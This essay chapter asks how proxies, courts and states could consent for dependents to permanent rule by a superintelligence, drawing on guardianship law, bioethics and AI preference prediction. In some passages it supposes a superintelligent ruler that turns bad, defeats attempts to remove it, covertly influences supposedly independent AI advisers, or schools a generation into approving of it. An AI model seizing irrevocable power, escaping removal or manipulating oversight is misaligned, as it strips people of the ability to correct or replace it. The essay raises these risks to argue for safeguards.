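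In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the justices voted eight to one to uphold the order. John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy, sterilised Carrie Buck that October. A social worker had described Buck's daughter Vivian as not quite normal at seven months old. Vivian later made her school's honour roll, before dying at eight.

More procedure would have done little for Carrie Buck, because the people who were supposed to oppose the Colony wanted it to win. A lawyer with no ties to the Colony might at least have produced her school records. If a superintelligence, or a government eager to install one, chose and paid the representatives of the world's dependents, the proceedings could look just as proper on paper.

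### An independent representative

When a parent has a conflict of interest, the usual remedy is a guardian ad litem. The Washington State Legislature defines this as someone appointed to inform the court about a person's needs and best interests and to represent them. The dissent in *Kirton* notes that Florida law provides for one when a parent's interests conflict with a child's. Such a guardian could question the father with the fatal disease and give an independent view of what acceptance would mean for his child. But the guardian would also live under the ruler and might be ill too. The guardian could therefore be independent only in the sense of having no special stake in the answer and not owing this job or future work to anyone who wants the father to accept.

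Appointing a separate guardian for each of more than two billion children is also impractical, but a children's commissioner could speak for many at once. Norway created the first national ombudsman for children in 1981, and England has had a commissioner since 2005. A government minister appoints the English commissioner, who can investigate and publish findings that embarrass ministers but has no general power to consent on children's behalf. A commissioner with that power would need much stronger protection from the government than the English one has.

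A court might instead let a few children represent the rest. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), Filipino children, acting through their parents, sued the environment secretary to cancel the country's logging licences. They said they represented their own generation and future generations. The Supreme Court of the Philippines accepted this, reasoning that each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next. It revived the suit, which a lower court had dismissed, but did not cancel any licences.

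The children in *Oposa* sued to preserve something for later generations. Losing would have left those generations no worse off than if nobody had sued, unless the judgment also barred them from suing. In *Arigo v. Swift* (2014), Marvic Leonen, a justice of the same court, warned that a representative suit could close off the arguments of people who took no part in it. He argued that courts should allow such a suit for the unborn only if nobody represented could have a contrary interest. Accepting a permanent ruler on behalf of future generations would fail that test, because some of them might want a different ruler.

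Living children may have conflicting interests too. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement that covered both people already ill from asbestos and people who had been exposed but were still well. The first group wanted generous payments immediately, while the second needed a fund that would last. Similarly, a child with leukaemia may need whatever the superintelligence can do this year, while a healthy child has more reason to care how it will behave in sixty years. Sick and healthy children should have separate representatives, and so should adults with lifelong disabilities, whose needs a commissioner for children could easily overlook.

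### An AI as guardian

Suppose an AI has spent twenty years helping to care for the woman with a profound intellectual disability. It recognises the sound she makes when she is in pain and remembers which carers frightened her. Her brother visits twice a year. If the court considered only skills and familiarity with her, the AI might be a better candidate than her brother to act for her.

AI guardians could meet a real need. The *Parham* majority acknowledged that a ward of the state may have no adult who knows the child thoroughly and cares deeply. Human guardians also have limited time. Under the Kansas draft, courts would have to consider a candidate's caseload, particularly if it exceeds 15. An AI could attend closely to thousands of people at once. It might also predict their preferences better than their families can, though a good prediction is still only evidence of what they want.

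Alaska's law, as Justia summarises it, lets a court appoint a competent adult, a public guardian, a private association or a nonprofit. An AI is none of these, but a nonprofit could be the guardian and let an AI do most of the work. The nonprofit would answer to the court, which could replace it. This seems sensible for meals, medical appointments and choosing a care home, as long as people who know the woman can challenge the AI's decisions.

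Wrigley's account suggests that the case for an AI proxy is stronger when someone with capacity appoints it in advance. The AI's authority would then come from the person's own choice, as a human agent's does. Some people may well prefer an AI to their relatives. But the six-year-old and the woman could not make such an appointment, so their AI guardian would have to get its authority from a court.

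None of this would let an AI guardian accept the superintelligence's permanent rule on a dependent's behalf. If the guardian and the superintelligence were the same system, it would be dealing with itself. A copy of the superintelligence, or a separate system it controlled, would also be too close, since the self-dealing rule already covers a conservator's siblings and businesses. An independent AI would have a better claim to advise, but people would have to establish its independence, and the superintelligence might be able to influence it in ways they could not detect.

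### One child, two parents and a state

Suppose the six-year-old's mother accepts the permanent ruler and the father refuses. Both are fit parents. Their government then announces that it accepts for every citizen, including all children.

The presumption in favour of parents cannot settle the disagreement between them, because it applies equally to both. When parents disagree about a school or a vaccination, a judge can decide that one question, and in many such cases either parent can return to court if circumstances change. Here, neither parent could return to court after a ruling for the mother, but she could try again next year if the judge sided with the father. Unless waiting would be disastrous, that is a good reason to let the father's refusal stand for now, while an independent guardian considers what the child stands to gain and lose.

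The government's announcement may be a law or a claim to consent on the child's behalf. A law binds children without their consent, as the tax code does, but a later legislature can normally repeal it. Consenting for a child requires a proxy's authority, which the government does not gain merely by disagreeing with a fit father. It therefore cannot impose the decision as a law and also treat it as final, as though it had validly consented for the child.

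The father's refusal is hard to act on, though, because a ruler of the whole world could hardly exempt one six-year-old. If his refusal blocked the arrangement, any parent could veto it for eight billion people, and if it had no effect, there was little point in asking him. An independent representative for all children could instead negotiate the terms. The representative might accept that children will live under the new ruler along with everyone else, but refuse to agree that they can never remove it. The father's child would then be governed like the neighbours' children, and could vote at eighteen on whether to keep the ruler.

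## Choosing by the dependent's best interests

A proxy with proper authority and no special stake in the answer still needs a way to choose. Under the *best interests* standard, the proxy does whatever is best for the dependent overall. English law applies this standard to children and to adults who lack capacity. A proxy can use it for all three of our people, including the woman with a profound intellectual disability.

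### The checklist in English law

Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out steps for deciding what is in a person's best interests, but the Act does not define the term. The decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether the person is likely to have capacity later and, if so, when. They must encourage the person to take part as fully as possible, and find out what they can about the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, giving particular weight to anything the person wrote while they had capacity. They should also consult carers and others interested in the person's welfare. A proxy who has done all this needs only to reasonably believe that the decision is in the person's best interests.

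According to Cardiff University's guide to the Act, nobody should decide for a person if the decision can wait until that person is likely to gain or regain capacity. Proxies must also consider which option would least restrict the person's rights and freedoms.

The UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013) concerned David James, a musician in his late sixties who had spent months on a ventilator. A stroke had left him with severe brain damage, but he still kissed his wife and enjoyed his family's visits. The hospital wanted permission to withhold three painful treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His doctors all agreed, but his family thought he would want to fight on, as he had with cancer. The trial judge sided with the family. After Mr James deteriorated sharply, the Court of Appeal sided with the hospital. He died on 31 December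 2012.

The UK Supreme Court accepted the Court of Appeal's result because of that deterioration, but preferred the trial judge's reasoning. Lady Hale said that decision-makers must consider a patient's welfare "in the widest sense", which includes family life as well as medical prospects. The test requires a court to consider matters from the particular patient's point of view, so she disagreed with an appeal judge who had suggested that a court unsure of a patient's wishes should assume he would act as a reasonable person would. The patient's wishes need not prevail, but they help to determine what is good for him.

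Lady Hale also said that the court should ask whether giving a treatment is in the patient's best interests, not whether withholding it is. Doctors need a justification for invading the body of someone who cannot consent. By analogy, anyone who wants a proxy to accept a permanent ruler should have to show that acceptance is best for the dependent. The analogy is imperfect because a patient can go without a treatment, but a child will live under some government whatever the proxy does.

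Her remarks on timing apply more directly. The trial judge thought further resuscitation would probably not be in Mr James's interests but declined to rule it out in advance, and Lady Hale praised this caution about circumstances that were "not fully predictable". That caution also applies to a proxy who accepts a permanent ruler for a six-year-old, because the proxy is deciding in advance for about seventy years.

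Section 4 does not cover six-year-olds, and Parliament did not write it for choosing governments. If we borrowed its steps, the child's proxy would have to consider that she will probably gain capacity, which again favours leaving the question of permanence open. The man with advanced dementia and the woman will not gain capacity by waiting, but the duty to consider the least restrictive option would still favour a removable ruler for them.

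### One standard for all ages

Kopelman (2009), in *Why the Capta's Baby Doe Rules Should Be Rejected*, argues for a single standard for children and impaired adults. The Baby Doe rules followed the 1982 death of an Indiana baby with Down's syndrome whose parents had refused life-saving surgery. To receive some federal funding, states had to require maximal treatment for infants under one unless the baby was irreversibly comatose, dying, or almost certain to die despite treatment that would itself be inhumane. A baby in constant pain who met none of these exceptions would have to stay on life support, although most adults in that position would choose comfort care. Kopelman thinks it unfair to impose on infants a policy that adults would reject for themselves.

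Kopelman's version of the best-interests standard has three requirements. Proxies should use the best available information to seek the greatest overall benefit and least burden for the person. Their choice must be at least acceptable to reasonable, informed people of good will who imagine themselves in that person's circumstances. It must also respect the moral and legal duties that others owe the person.

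Under the fairness argument, competent adults who would refuse to live under a ruler they could never remove should not accept one for their children. The argument gives children no special protection if most adults would gladly accept such a ruler, though a proxy must still consider that a child has more years to lose.

The second requirement is harder to apply. Kopelman concedes that the standard is hard to use when people disagree about which options are unreasonable. A proxy deciding on surgery for a baby's heart defect can draw on expert recommendations and the results of earlier operations. Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so reasonable people have much less evidence to judge by.

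### When the state may overrule a parent

Even if parents should aim at what is best for their child, the state may not be justified in stepping in whenever they fall short. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, gives the example of a parent who drives their children to a coffee shop. The trip exposes the children to some risk for the parent's benefit, but few people would say the parent must stay home. Diekema would let the state override a refusal of treatment only if the refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the alternatives.

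This *harm threshold* has further conditions. The harm must be imminent, and the treatment must be necessary, proven to work and clearly worth its burdens. The state must use the least intrusive option that works and treat similar cases alike, and it must expect most parents to find its action reasonable. In one case that Diekema discusses, Christian Scientist parents in Delaware refused chemotherapy for their son, Colin Newmark, who had Burkitt's lymphoma. He would die without the treatment and had less than a 40% chance of surviving with it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the refusal stand because the treatment was so dangerous and likely to fail.

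Parents who refused superintelligent rule for their child would have a stronger case in one respect than the Newmarks had for refusing chemotherapy, because chemotherapy has a track record and superintelligent rule has none. Even if refusal meant an imminent catastrophe, a state following Diekema's conditions would have to choose a removable ruler over an irrevocable one if the removable ruler could avert it. The state could more easily overrule parents who accepted an irrevocable grant of power, because their choice could significantly increase the child's risk of serious harm if a removable ruler was available.

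In *How should we decide how to treat the child*, Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023) defend the best interests standard against the harm threshold. They argue that a father's freedom to run his own life does not give him the freedom to run his daughter's. He may know better than anyone what she likes and fears without knowing what is best for her, and his love for her may cloud his judgment. They quote an English judge who wrote of "the flattering voice of hope" in a case about a gravely ill child. Such hope may also make it hard for a parent whose child has leukaemia to assess a superintelligence that offers a cure.

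When a dispute about a child's treatment reaches an English court, the court already decides what is best for the child without applying a harm threshold, as Archard and colleagues recommend. But the court can draw on doctors who have treated the same illness, whereas a government that wanted to accept a superintelligence would have no comparable experience. It seems sensible to require proxies to choose by the dependent's best interests, and to require the state to meet something like Diekema's harm threshold before it imposes a ruler on children whose parents refuse.

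### Goods that people want whatever else they want

A proxy for a six-year-old cannot know whether she will grow up to be a monk's disciple or a stockbroker. Rawls (1999) gives a rule for such cases in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines people agreeing on principles for their society without knowing their place in it. Because immaturity or injury might leave them unable to manage their own affairs, they settle in advance how others may act for them. A proxy should follow the person's settled preferences if they are known and not irrational. The less the proxy knows about the person, the more the proxy should rely on *primary goods*, which people want "whatever else" they want. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Diekema quotes, gives liberty, health and opportunity as examples.

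The rule does not settle the matter alone, because a superintelligence might provide excellent health care and plenty of opportunity while permanently removing political liberty. Rawls also requires proxies to be able to argue that the person will accept their decision once able to reason. But he denies that later acceptance is enough. If some psychological process could convert a person to a new religion against her will and leave her sincerely attached to it, it would still be wrong to use it. A superintelligence that ran the schools for a generation could probably raise adults who approved of it, and their approval would be poor evidence that their parents had chosen well.

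If the ruler is reliably benevolent, though, welfare favours accepting its authority. It might slow the man's dementia, keep the child safe from war and make sure that nobody ever mistreats the woman. Her brother would need a very good reason to refuse that protection for her. Rawls describes a classical liberal view that living under a good sovereign who upheld the law and people's other freedoms would be far better than having political liberty without those freedoms. He also compares government to a ship, whose passengers let the captain steer because he knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. A superintelligence would easily know more than we do, but it is much less clear that it would want what we want, and it might not be harmed if its decisions turned out badly for us.

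### A worked comparison

To see how sure a proxy must be, suppose a six-year-old's proxy can accept the ruler permanently, accept it on terms that let people remove it, or refuse. We can set the value of refusing at zero and use assumed, not measured, values for the other two options.

| Choice | Good ruler | Bad ruler | Expected value at a 10% risk of a bad ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable grant | +10 | −100 | −1 |
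| Revocable grant | +9 | −10 | +7.1 |

A revocable grant of authority is worth slightly less than an irrevocable one under a good ruler, because supervision takes resources and people might dismiss the ruler by mistake. It is much better under a bad ruler, because the harm stops when people remove the ruler. Suppose the irrevocable grant is worth 10 under a good ruler and −100 under a bad one, while the revocable grant is worth 9 and −10. At a 10% risk of a bad ruler, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 for the irrevocable grant and 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.1 for the revocable one.

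More generally, let *p* be the chance that the ruler is bad. Compared with a revocable grant, an irrevocable one scores 1 point more if the ruler is good and 90 points less if it is bad. The irrevocable grant therefore has the higher expected score only if 1 − *p* > 90*p*, or *p* < 1/91 (about 1.1%). A proxy who is 98% sure that the ruler is good should still insist on a way to remove it, because a 2% chance of a bad ruler is above that threshold.

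The answer changes if the revocable grant is not available. The irrevocable grant is better than refusing whenever *p* is below 1/11 (about 9%), so a proxy who put the risk at 5% should then accept it. This gives anyone who wants permanent power a reason to tell proxies that no revocable grant is available, and proxies should be skeptical of that claim.

The figure of −10 also depends on people being able to remove a bad ruler. If a bad ruler would defeat their efforts nine times in ten, the figure falls to −91. At a 10% risk of a bad ruler, both grants are then worth −1, and refusing is better than either.

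In the model, the ruler is also either good or bad from the start, but a ruler could change. One with a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning bad each year has nearly a 7% chance of doing so within seventy years. If the grant were revocable, people could revise their estimate as they watched the ruler govern. Refusal is also not always worth zero, because it might lead to disaster and can close off futures as well.

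Finally, the values differ between dependents. The man with advanced dementia may have three years to live, so for him the value of a bad ruler is much closer to zero than −100, and permanence hardly matters. If his daughter considers only his comfort, she might accept terms that a child's proxy should refuse, and the same ruler would govern the child. But the UK Supreme Court cites the Law Commission's view that best interests may include a person's "altruistic sentiments and concern for others". If he loved his grandchildren, his daughter should also consider their future.

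### Self-government as an interest

The example assigns no value to self-government. Suppose that losing it permanently lowered the child's score by one point, however well the ruler behaved. The irrevocable grant would then have no advantage even under a good ruler, and no degree of certainty that the ruler is good could make it the better choice. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether permanently losing self-government really harms a child who is ruled well.

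Rawls thinks self-government is more than a means to good laws. Citizens who share in it gain a secure sense of their own worth, and they learn to consider other people's interests and to justify their opinions to others. For a six-year-old who would otherwise grow up to do these things, losing them is plausibly a harm. A benevolent ruler could reduce this harm by letting towns and schools govern themselves, but the child would still lose her equal say over the basic terms on which everyone lives.

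The woman with a profound intellectual disability would not get these benefits. She will never vote, and as far as anyone can tell, losing the vote would not lower her opinion of herself. Some people may think it is good for her to be an equal citizen of a self-governing people even if she never knows it. That is a reasonable claim about justice but a weak one about her welfare. She still has a strong practical interest in other people's self-government, because she depends on them to vote out a government that neglects her.

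### Whose values

A proxy's own values can influence the numbers they choose. *The theorisation of 'best interests' in bioethical accounts of decision-making* reports critics' objection that best interests is so vague that any arbitrary set of factors can decide the outcome, and notes that the UN disability committee rejects the principle. Diekema points out that Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion for their child may sincerely believe they are protecting the child's salvation. Similarly, a parent who regarded obedience to a machine as idolatry might give even a good ruler −100. A parent who had survived a civil war might rate permanent rule by a bad ruler at only −30, which would raise the threshold for accepting it from 1.1% to about 4.8%.

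Even experts can misjudge a patient's best interests. In Mr James's case, an independent specialist first advised against continuing even his current treatment because he would never work as a musician again. The specialist later withdrew that advice, but the trial judge gave the revised opinion no additional weight.

In *Rawls and Children*, Evers makes a related objection to Rawls. People actually make some good choices and some bad ones. Evers argues that using the term "real will" for the choices we approve of does little more than rename good and bad choices. A proxy who says that a child would rationally want this ruler may only mean that the proxy wants this ruler.

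One reply is that proxies should try to adopt the dependent's own values. An essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, welcomed the ruling on Mr James because it put the actual patient's view ahead of a theoretical reasonable patient's. Kopelman replies that the proxy's values may legitimately shape the choice, but only within limits set by evidence and by duties to the dependent. Parents who treat cancer with warm baths, for example, are wrong. Archard and colleagues add that the harm threshold is no more neutral, since harm means a setback to someone's interests. These replies show that the best-interests standard is no worse than its rivals in this respect. They help least where evidence is scarce, and there is little evidence about how a superintelligence would rule.

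AI might help correct human bias. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues suggest in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (2026) that using AI to predict patients' preferences could make best-interests decisions more accurate and consistent. That seems promising in intensive care, but a superintelligence that predicted whether people would want its own rule would again be self-dealing. It also should not be able to avoid the best-interests standard by calling the question technical. English law now applies a similar rule to hospitals. The Court of Appeal held in 2026 that a hospital cannot avoid a best-interests analysis by describing the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment as a purely clinical decision (*Townsend v Epsom and St Helier*, Solicitors Journal).

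The woman has no view of government for her brother to adopt, so he will always have to rely partly on his own. If he misjudges what is good for her but chooses a removable ruler, a later proxy can at least try to correct the mistake.

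## Choosing as the dependent would choose

Suppose the man with advanced dementia spent much of his life campaigning against unelected power, and his daughter thinks a superintelligence would look after him very well. Under the best-interests standard, she must weigh his old opinions alongside everything else that bears on his welfare. Under *substituted judgment*, she must choose what he would choose if he could, even if she thinks he would be wrong. American law generally prefers substituted judgment for adults who once had capacity, and falls back on best interests if nobody can tell what they would have wanted.

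### From an allowance to a ventilator

Courts first used this standard to make decisions about an incapacitated person's money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), relatives of a wealthy man named Hinde, whom the law classed as a lunatic, wanted an allowance from his estate. They had no legal claim to it, and paying them would leave Hinde poorer. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, reasoned that the court should do what Hinde would probably have done if he were sane, and that no sane man of his means would want close relatives to end up begging. The court kept control of the estate, so it could reduce or stop the allowance later.

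In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to life support. Karen Ann Quinlan, who had collapsed at 21, was in a persistent vegetative state, and her father wanted authority to switch off her ventilator. Friends recalled her saying that she would not want machines to keep her alive, but the judges thought these remarks too remote and impersonal to count for much. They let her family decide whether she would refuse the ventilator, and added that the great majority of people in her position would refuse it. They therefore relied more on her family's judgment and what most people would want than on evidence about Quinlan herself. Doctors weaned her off the ventilator that May, and she unexpectedly went on breathing until 1985.

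Massachusetts law gives more weight to what the person actually said. Under *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), a preference that someone expressed while presumably competent carries great weight unless a judge finds that they lacked capacity when expressing it, or that on reflection they would abandon it in their changed circumstances. The man's daughter could try the second exception. She might say that her father opposed governments run by unelected people but never considered one that could slow his dementia. But he presumably knew that dictators sometimes build good hospitals, and he opposed dictatorship anyway. Hardly anyone with advanced dementia has left an opinion about superintelligent rule in particular, so a proxy who wanted to set aside a lifetime's political views could nearly always say that circumstances had changed.

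### People who never had capacity

In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts used substituted judgment for Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had a profound intellectual disability and had never been competent. Chemotherapy offered a 30% to 50% chance of remission, typically lasting between two and thirteen months. Most patients accept it, but Saikewicz would have suffered without knowing why, and staff would probably have had to restrain him. The court asked what he would choose if he could decide competently while taking into account that he was not competent and never would be. On that basis it upheld a decision to withhold the treatment. Casebriefs' *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, a summary for law students, states a broader rule than the court's reasoning supports, that a person incompetent from birth is not required to receive lifesaving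 treatment.

This imagined chooser understands leukaemia and remission, but knows that he will go through the treatment understanding neither. None of the chooser's reasons is an opinion that Saikewicz ever held about medicine. In effect, the judges asked what chemotherapy would be like for this man rather than for a typical patient, which is a good question but concerns his interests rather than his opinions.

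New York's judges disagreed about the same problem. John Storar, a 52-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability, was dying of bladder cancer, and his mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions. Boehm, the trial judge, found no precedent in the state and sided with her. An appeal court agreed, holding in *In re Storar* that Storar had the same right to refuse treatment as other patients and that his mother could exercise it for him.

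The state's highest court reversed them in *Matter of Storar* (1981). The court thought that asking what Storar would want if he were competent was unrealistic, and cited an expert who had compared it to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer. In the companion case, *Eichner v. Dillon*, the court could rely on what the patient had said while competent. Brother Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, was on a respirator in a permanent vegetative state. He had discussed the Quinlan case with others in his order and told them that he would not want such treatment, so the court accepted that doctors could stop it. New York courts later summarised the rule as requiring "clear and convincing" evidence that a once-competent person wished to end life-sustaining treatment.

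The *Storar* ruling seems right about the hypothetical question, but it had cruel results because someone who had never been competent could not supply the evidence it required. As New York courts recounted in a later case, Sheila Pouliot, a 47-year-old woman with a profound intellectual disability, had to undergo treatment that made her death slow and needlessly painful. The public outcry led the legislature to change the law. Proxies for people like her need some way to decide, but they can use the person's interests without inventing an opinion for her.

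The woman in our example has no view on constitutions, just as Saikewicz had none on chemotherapy. Her brother could follow the Massachusetts court and ask what she would choose if she briefly understood everything and knew she would then go back to living as she does now. She would presumably want gentle carers, familiar music and protection from people who frighten her. Several kinds of government could provide these, and nothing in her life indicates which she would prefer.

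The year after the Saikewicz opinion, the Massachusetts court said in *Custody of a Minor* that substituted judgment and best interests are essentially the same in a child's case. The parents of a little boy with leukaemia had stopped his chemotherapy, a three-year programme that was the only effective treatment known, and the court ordered it to continue. If the court was right, a proxy for the six-year-old gains nothing by asking what she would choose, unless the adult she will become can supply an answer.

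### How often proxies guess right

Substituted judgment makes the most sense for people who once had capacity, but it still requires their proxies to guess correctly what they would want. Researchers cannot check the guess with an unconscious patient, so they usually describe a hypothetical illness to someone who is still competent, ask what treatment that person would want, and separately ask the likely proxy to predict the answer.

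*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 such studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies correctly predicted the patients' choices about 68% of the time. Proxies chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Several studies found that doctors did even worse.

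Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they do not. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%, so knowing the patient for years gave the proxies no measurable advantage. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

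The rule works because Americans largely agree about permanent unconsciousness. In one national survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Nobody has comparable evidence about permanent rule by a superintelligence, and a daughter who had never heard her father mention the subject might well predict his choice correctly less than 68% of the time.

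Proxies seem to predict a person's choice much better when the type of decision is familiar. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency patients who had not come in with a stroke, and the relatives or friends they named as proxies, asking each person separately about four imaginary strokes. Patients and proxies agreed 96% of the time on whether to use a standard clot-dissolving drug, 87% on whether to have a clot-removal procedure instead, and 74% on whether to join an ordinary drug trial. For a more complicated trial that would assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better, agreement fell to 49%, about the level expected by chance. The proxies still rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average. Choosing a permanent ruler is much more like joining the more complicated trial than taking the standard drug.

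### Why 96% can be a poor result

If nearly everyone gives the same answer, proxies will often agree with patients by luck. *Cohen's kappa* is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The first stroke scenario, about the standard drug, gave these results:

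| | Patient would accept | Patient would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy would accept | 191 | 4 |
| Proxy would refuse | 4 | 1 |

The observed agreement is 192 out of 200, or 96%. In total, 195 patients and 195 proxies accepted, which is 97.5% of each group. If we shuffled the proxies' answers at random, a patient and proxy would both accept in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of pairs and both refuse in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%, so the chance agreement is about 95.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. The proxies matched the patients only slightly more often than the shuffled answers would.

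Bryant and colleagues think kappa is misleading here because a few disagreements can drag it close to zero when almost everyone accepts, a problem statisticians call the "kappa paradox". They prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes out at 0.96. The higher figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often it will treat stroke patients as they would wish. But someone who would refuse the drug has reason to care that the proxies recognised only one of the five refusers. Five people are too few to prove much, though the ordinary drug trial followed a similar pattern, with proxies agreeing for only nine of the 43 patients who wanted to join.

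A proxy who accepted the standard drug for everybody, without consulting them, would have been right 97.5% of the time and beaten the real proxies. If 950 out of 1,000 dependents would accept superintelligent rule if they could decide, a proxy who says yes for all of them is right 95% of the time but wrong about every dissenter. The observed agreement and the chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. If the same proportion held among the world's 2.4 billion children, proxies using this method would accept on behalf of about 120 million who would have refused.

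A better method might have a lower accuracy. Suppose another proxy spots 40 of the 50 dissenters but also mistakes 95 of the 950 accepters for dissenters. It is right about 895 people, an accuracy of 89.5%. Which of the two proxies is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Failing to accept for someone who would have accepted usually just delays them, unless waiting means disaster. Accepting for someone who would not have done so harms them much more if nobody can ever reverse it, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a proxy should agree to an irrevocable grant of authority.

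### Machines that predict preferences

If a rule that uses no information about a patient can predict the patient's choices as well as family can, a machine with a lot of information about the patient might do better. The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor that would compare patients with demographically similar people in large surveys. Critics objected that this treats someone as a typical member of a group instead of respecting their own values. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version called P4, which would use a large language model trained on material from the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts and records of past decisions.

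Researchers have since built simpler predictors. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models built on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals are likely to hold, and the third added richer personal information. All three beat the participants' partners at predicting whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and the best was 70.6% accurate. But the models answered one familiar medical question with two possible answers, and overall accuracy does not show how well they predicted the choices of people in the minority.

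Language models have reached similar accuracy. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Newer models may do considerably better. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model personalised with interview data predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks.

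Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully validate any method of this kind, human or machine. An incapacitated patient cannot confirm the prediction and may die without regaining capacity, and one who recovers may have changed during the illness. They suggest testing predictors on competent people, as researchers already do with human proxies. Researchers could run a similar test for superintelligent rule by asking healthy adults whether they would accept it and checking whether a model could predict their answers from their past writing. But the adults would be guessing how they would feel about something nobody has experienced, so even a perfect score would only show that the model could predict their guesses.

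In a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% supported using a preference predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide (cited in Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*). Someone who chooses a predictor in advance gives its predictions some authority of their own, as they would by appointing an agent. The P4 team at the National University of Singapore is developing a "patient co-pilot" that learns people's priorities by presenting them with scenarios. With such a tool, the man with dementia could have recorded years ago what he thought about permanent rule by a machine.

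### Retrieving what someone said

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. If a patient once wrote to a friend that she would hate to live on a machine, her family can read the message and see when and why she sent it. Training a model on the message removes that context. If she never said anything relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns learned from other people, though its answer may still sound like her.

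Predicting a patient's choice is harder when the evidence is mixed. Marchegiani imagines Alice, whose church teaches that it is a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. Alice repeated this view for most of her life, but recently confided doubts to a close friend while hiding them from her family. A model trained on everything she wrote would probably reproduce the older view, because it appears more often. Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that quotes the patient's statements on both sides and shows their sources, leaving the family and doctors to interpret them. This creates a privacy risk, since verbatim messages may expose an affair or a friend's secrets.

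This is persuasive about Alice, but on most political questions the evidence falls somewhere between a direct statement and nothing. The man never mentioned superintelligence, but he wrote letters against emergency powers and once praised a central bank for being out of politicians' reach. This evidence is relevant but doesn't settle the question, so somebody has to infer what he would have chosen. A search tool would find the letters and let his daughter, or anyone who disagreed with her, argue about what they imply, while a predictor would give only its conclusion. With stakes this high, the letters seem more useful, and she could still ask a predictor for a second opinion if it had no connection with the proposed ruler.

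Marco Annoni, another critic of P4, thinks that even a correct prediction would not respect a patient's autonomy, because what matters is that patients decide for themselves. This objection is strong in politics. Even if a model predicted my vote with complete accuracy, I would still not have voted. A prediction can help a proxy decide, but the decision is still the proxy's, and the proxy remains accountable for it.

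### The adult the child will become

The six-year-old has left no letters to consult, but she will probably have political opinions at eighteen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) asks whether an AI that could predict a child's future preferences should influence decisions made now. No such system exists. The paper's main example is Hannah, a 12-year-old who will probably die within months without a heart transplant and does not want one. She is based on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a transplant in 2008, later changed her mind, and said at 18 that she was glad she had.

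Two questions about a child's future views are easy to confuse. The *counterfactual question* is what the future adult would decide if she could travel back and make the choice herself. The *future endorsement question* is whether she will be glad of what others decided. The answers can differ, particularly if the decision changed her. A woman whose parents emigrated when she was six may be glad they did, because her friends and work are in the new country, and still think that in their place she would have stayed. Substituted judgment requires an answer to the first question, but almost all the evidence that researchers could collect from adults answers the second.

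Even a reliable answer to the first question would not give the future adult a right to decide. When a man loses capacity, his earlier self has a claim to direct what happens next, because he existed, had a stake in his own future, and could hope that others would follow his wishes. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a child's future adult self has no such claim, because that adult does not exist yet and the decision may affect which adult comes to exist. If Hannah refuses the transplant and dies, no adult Hannah will ever exist to have authority over her. They conclude that predicted preferences can help a proxy judge a child's best interests, but cannot support substituted judgment of the kind used for adults.

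We often postpone a decision, such as whether to get a tattoo, until a child is eighteen and can make it herself. A supporter of superintelligent rule might reply that we needn't wait if we can predict what she will say at eighteen. Wilkinson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It has some force when waiting is impossible, as it was for Hannah. When we can wait, asking her at eighteen is more reliable than predicting her answer, and it lets her decide.

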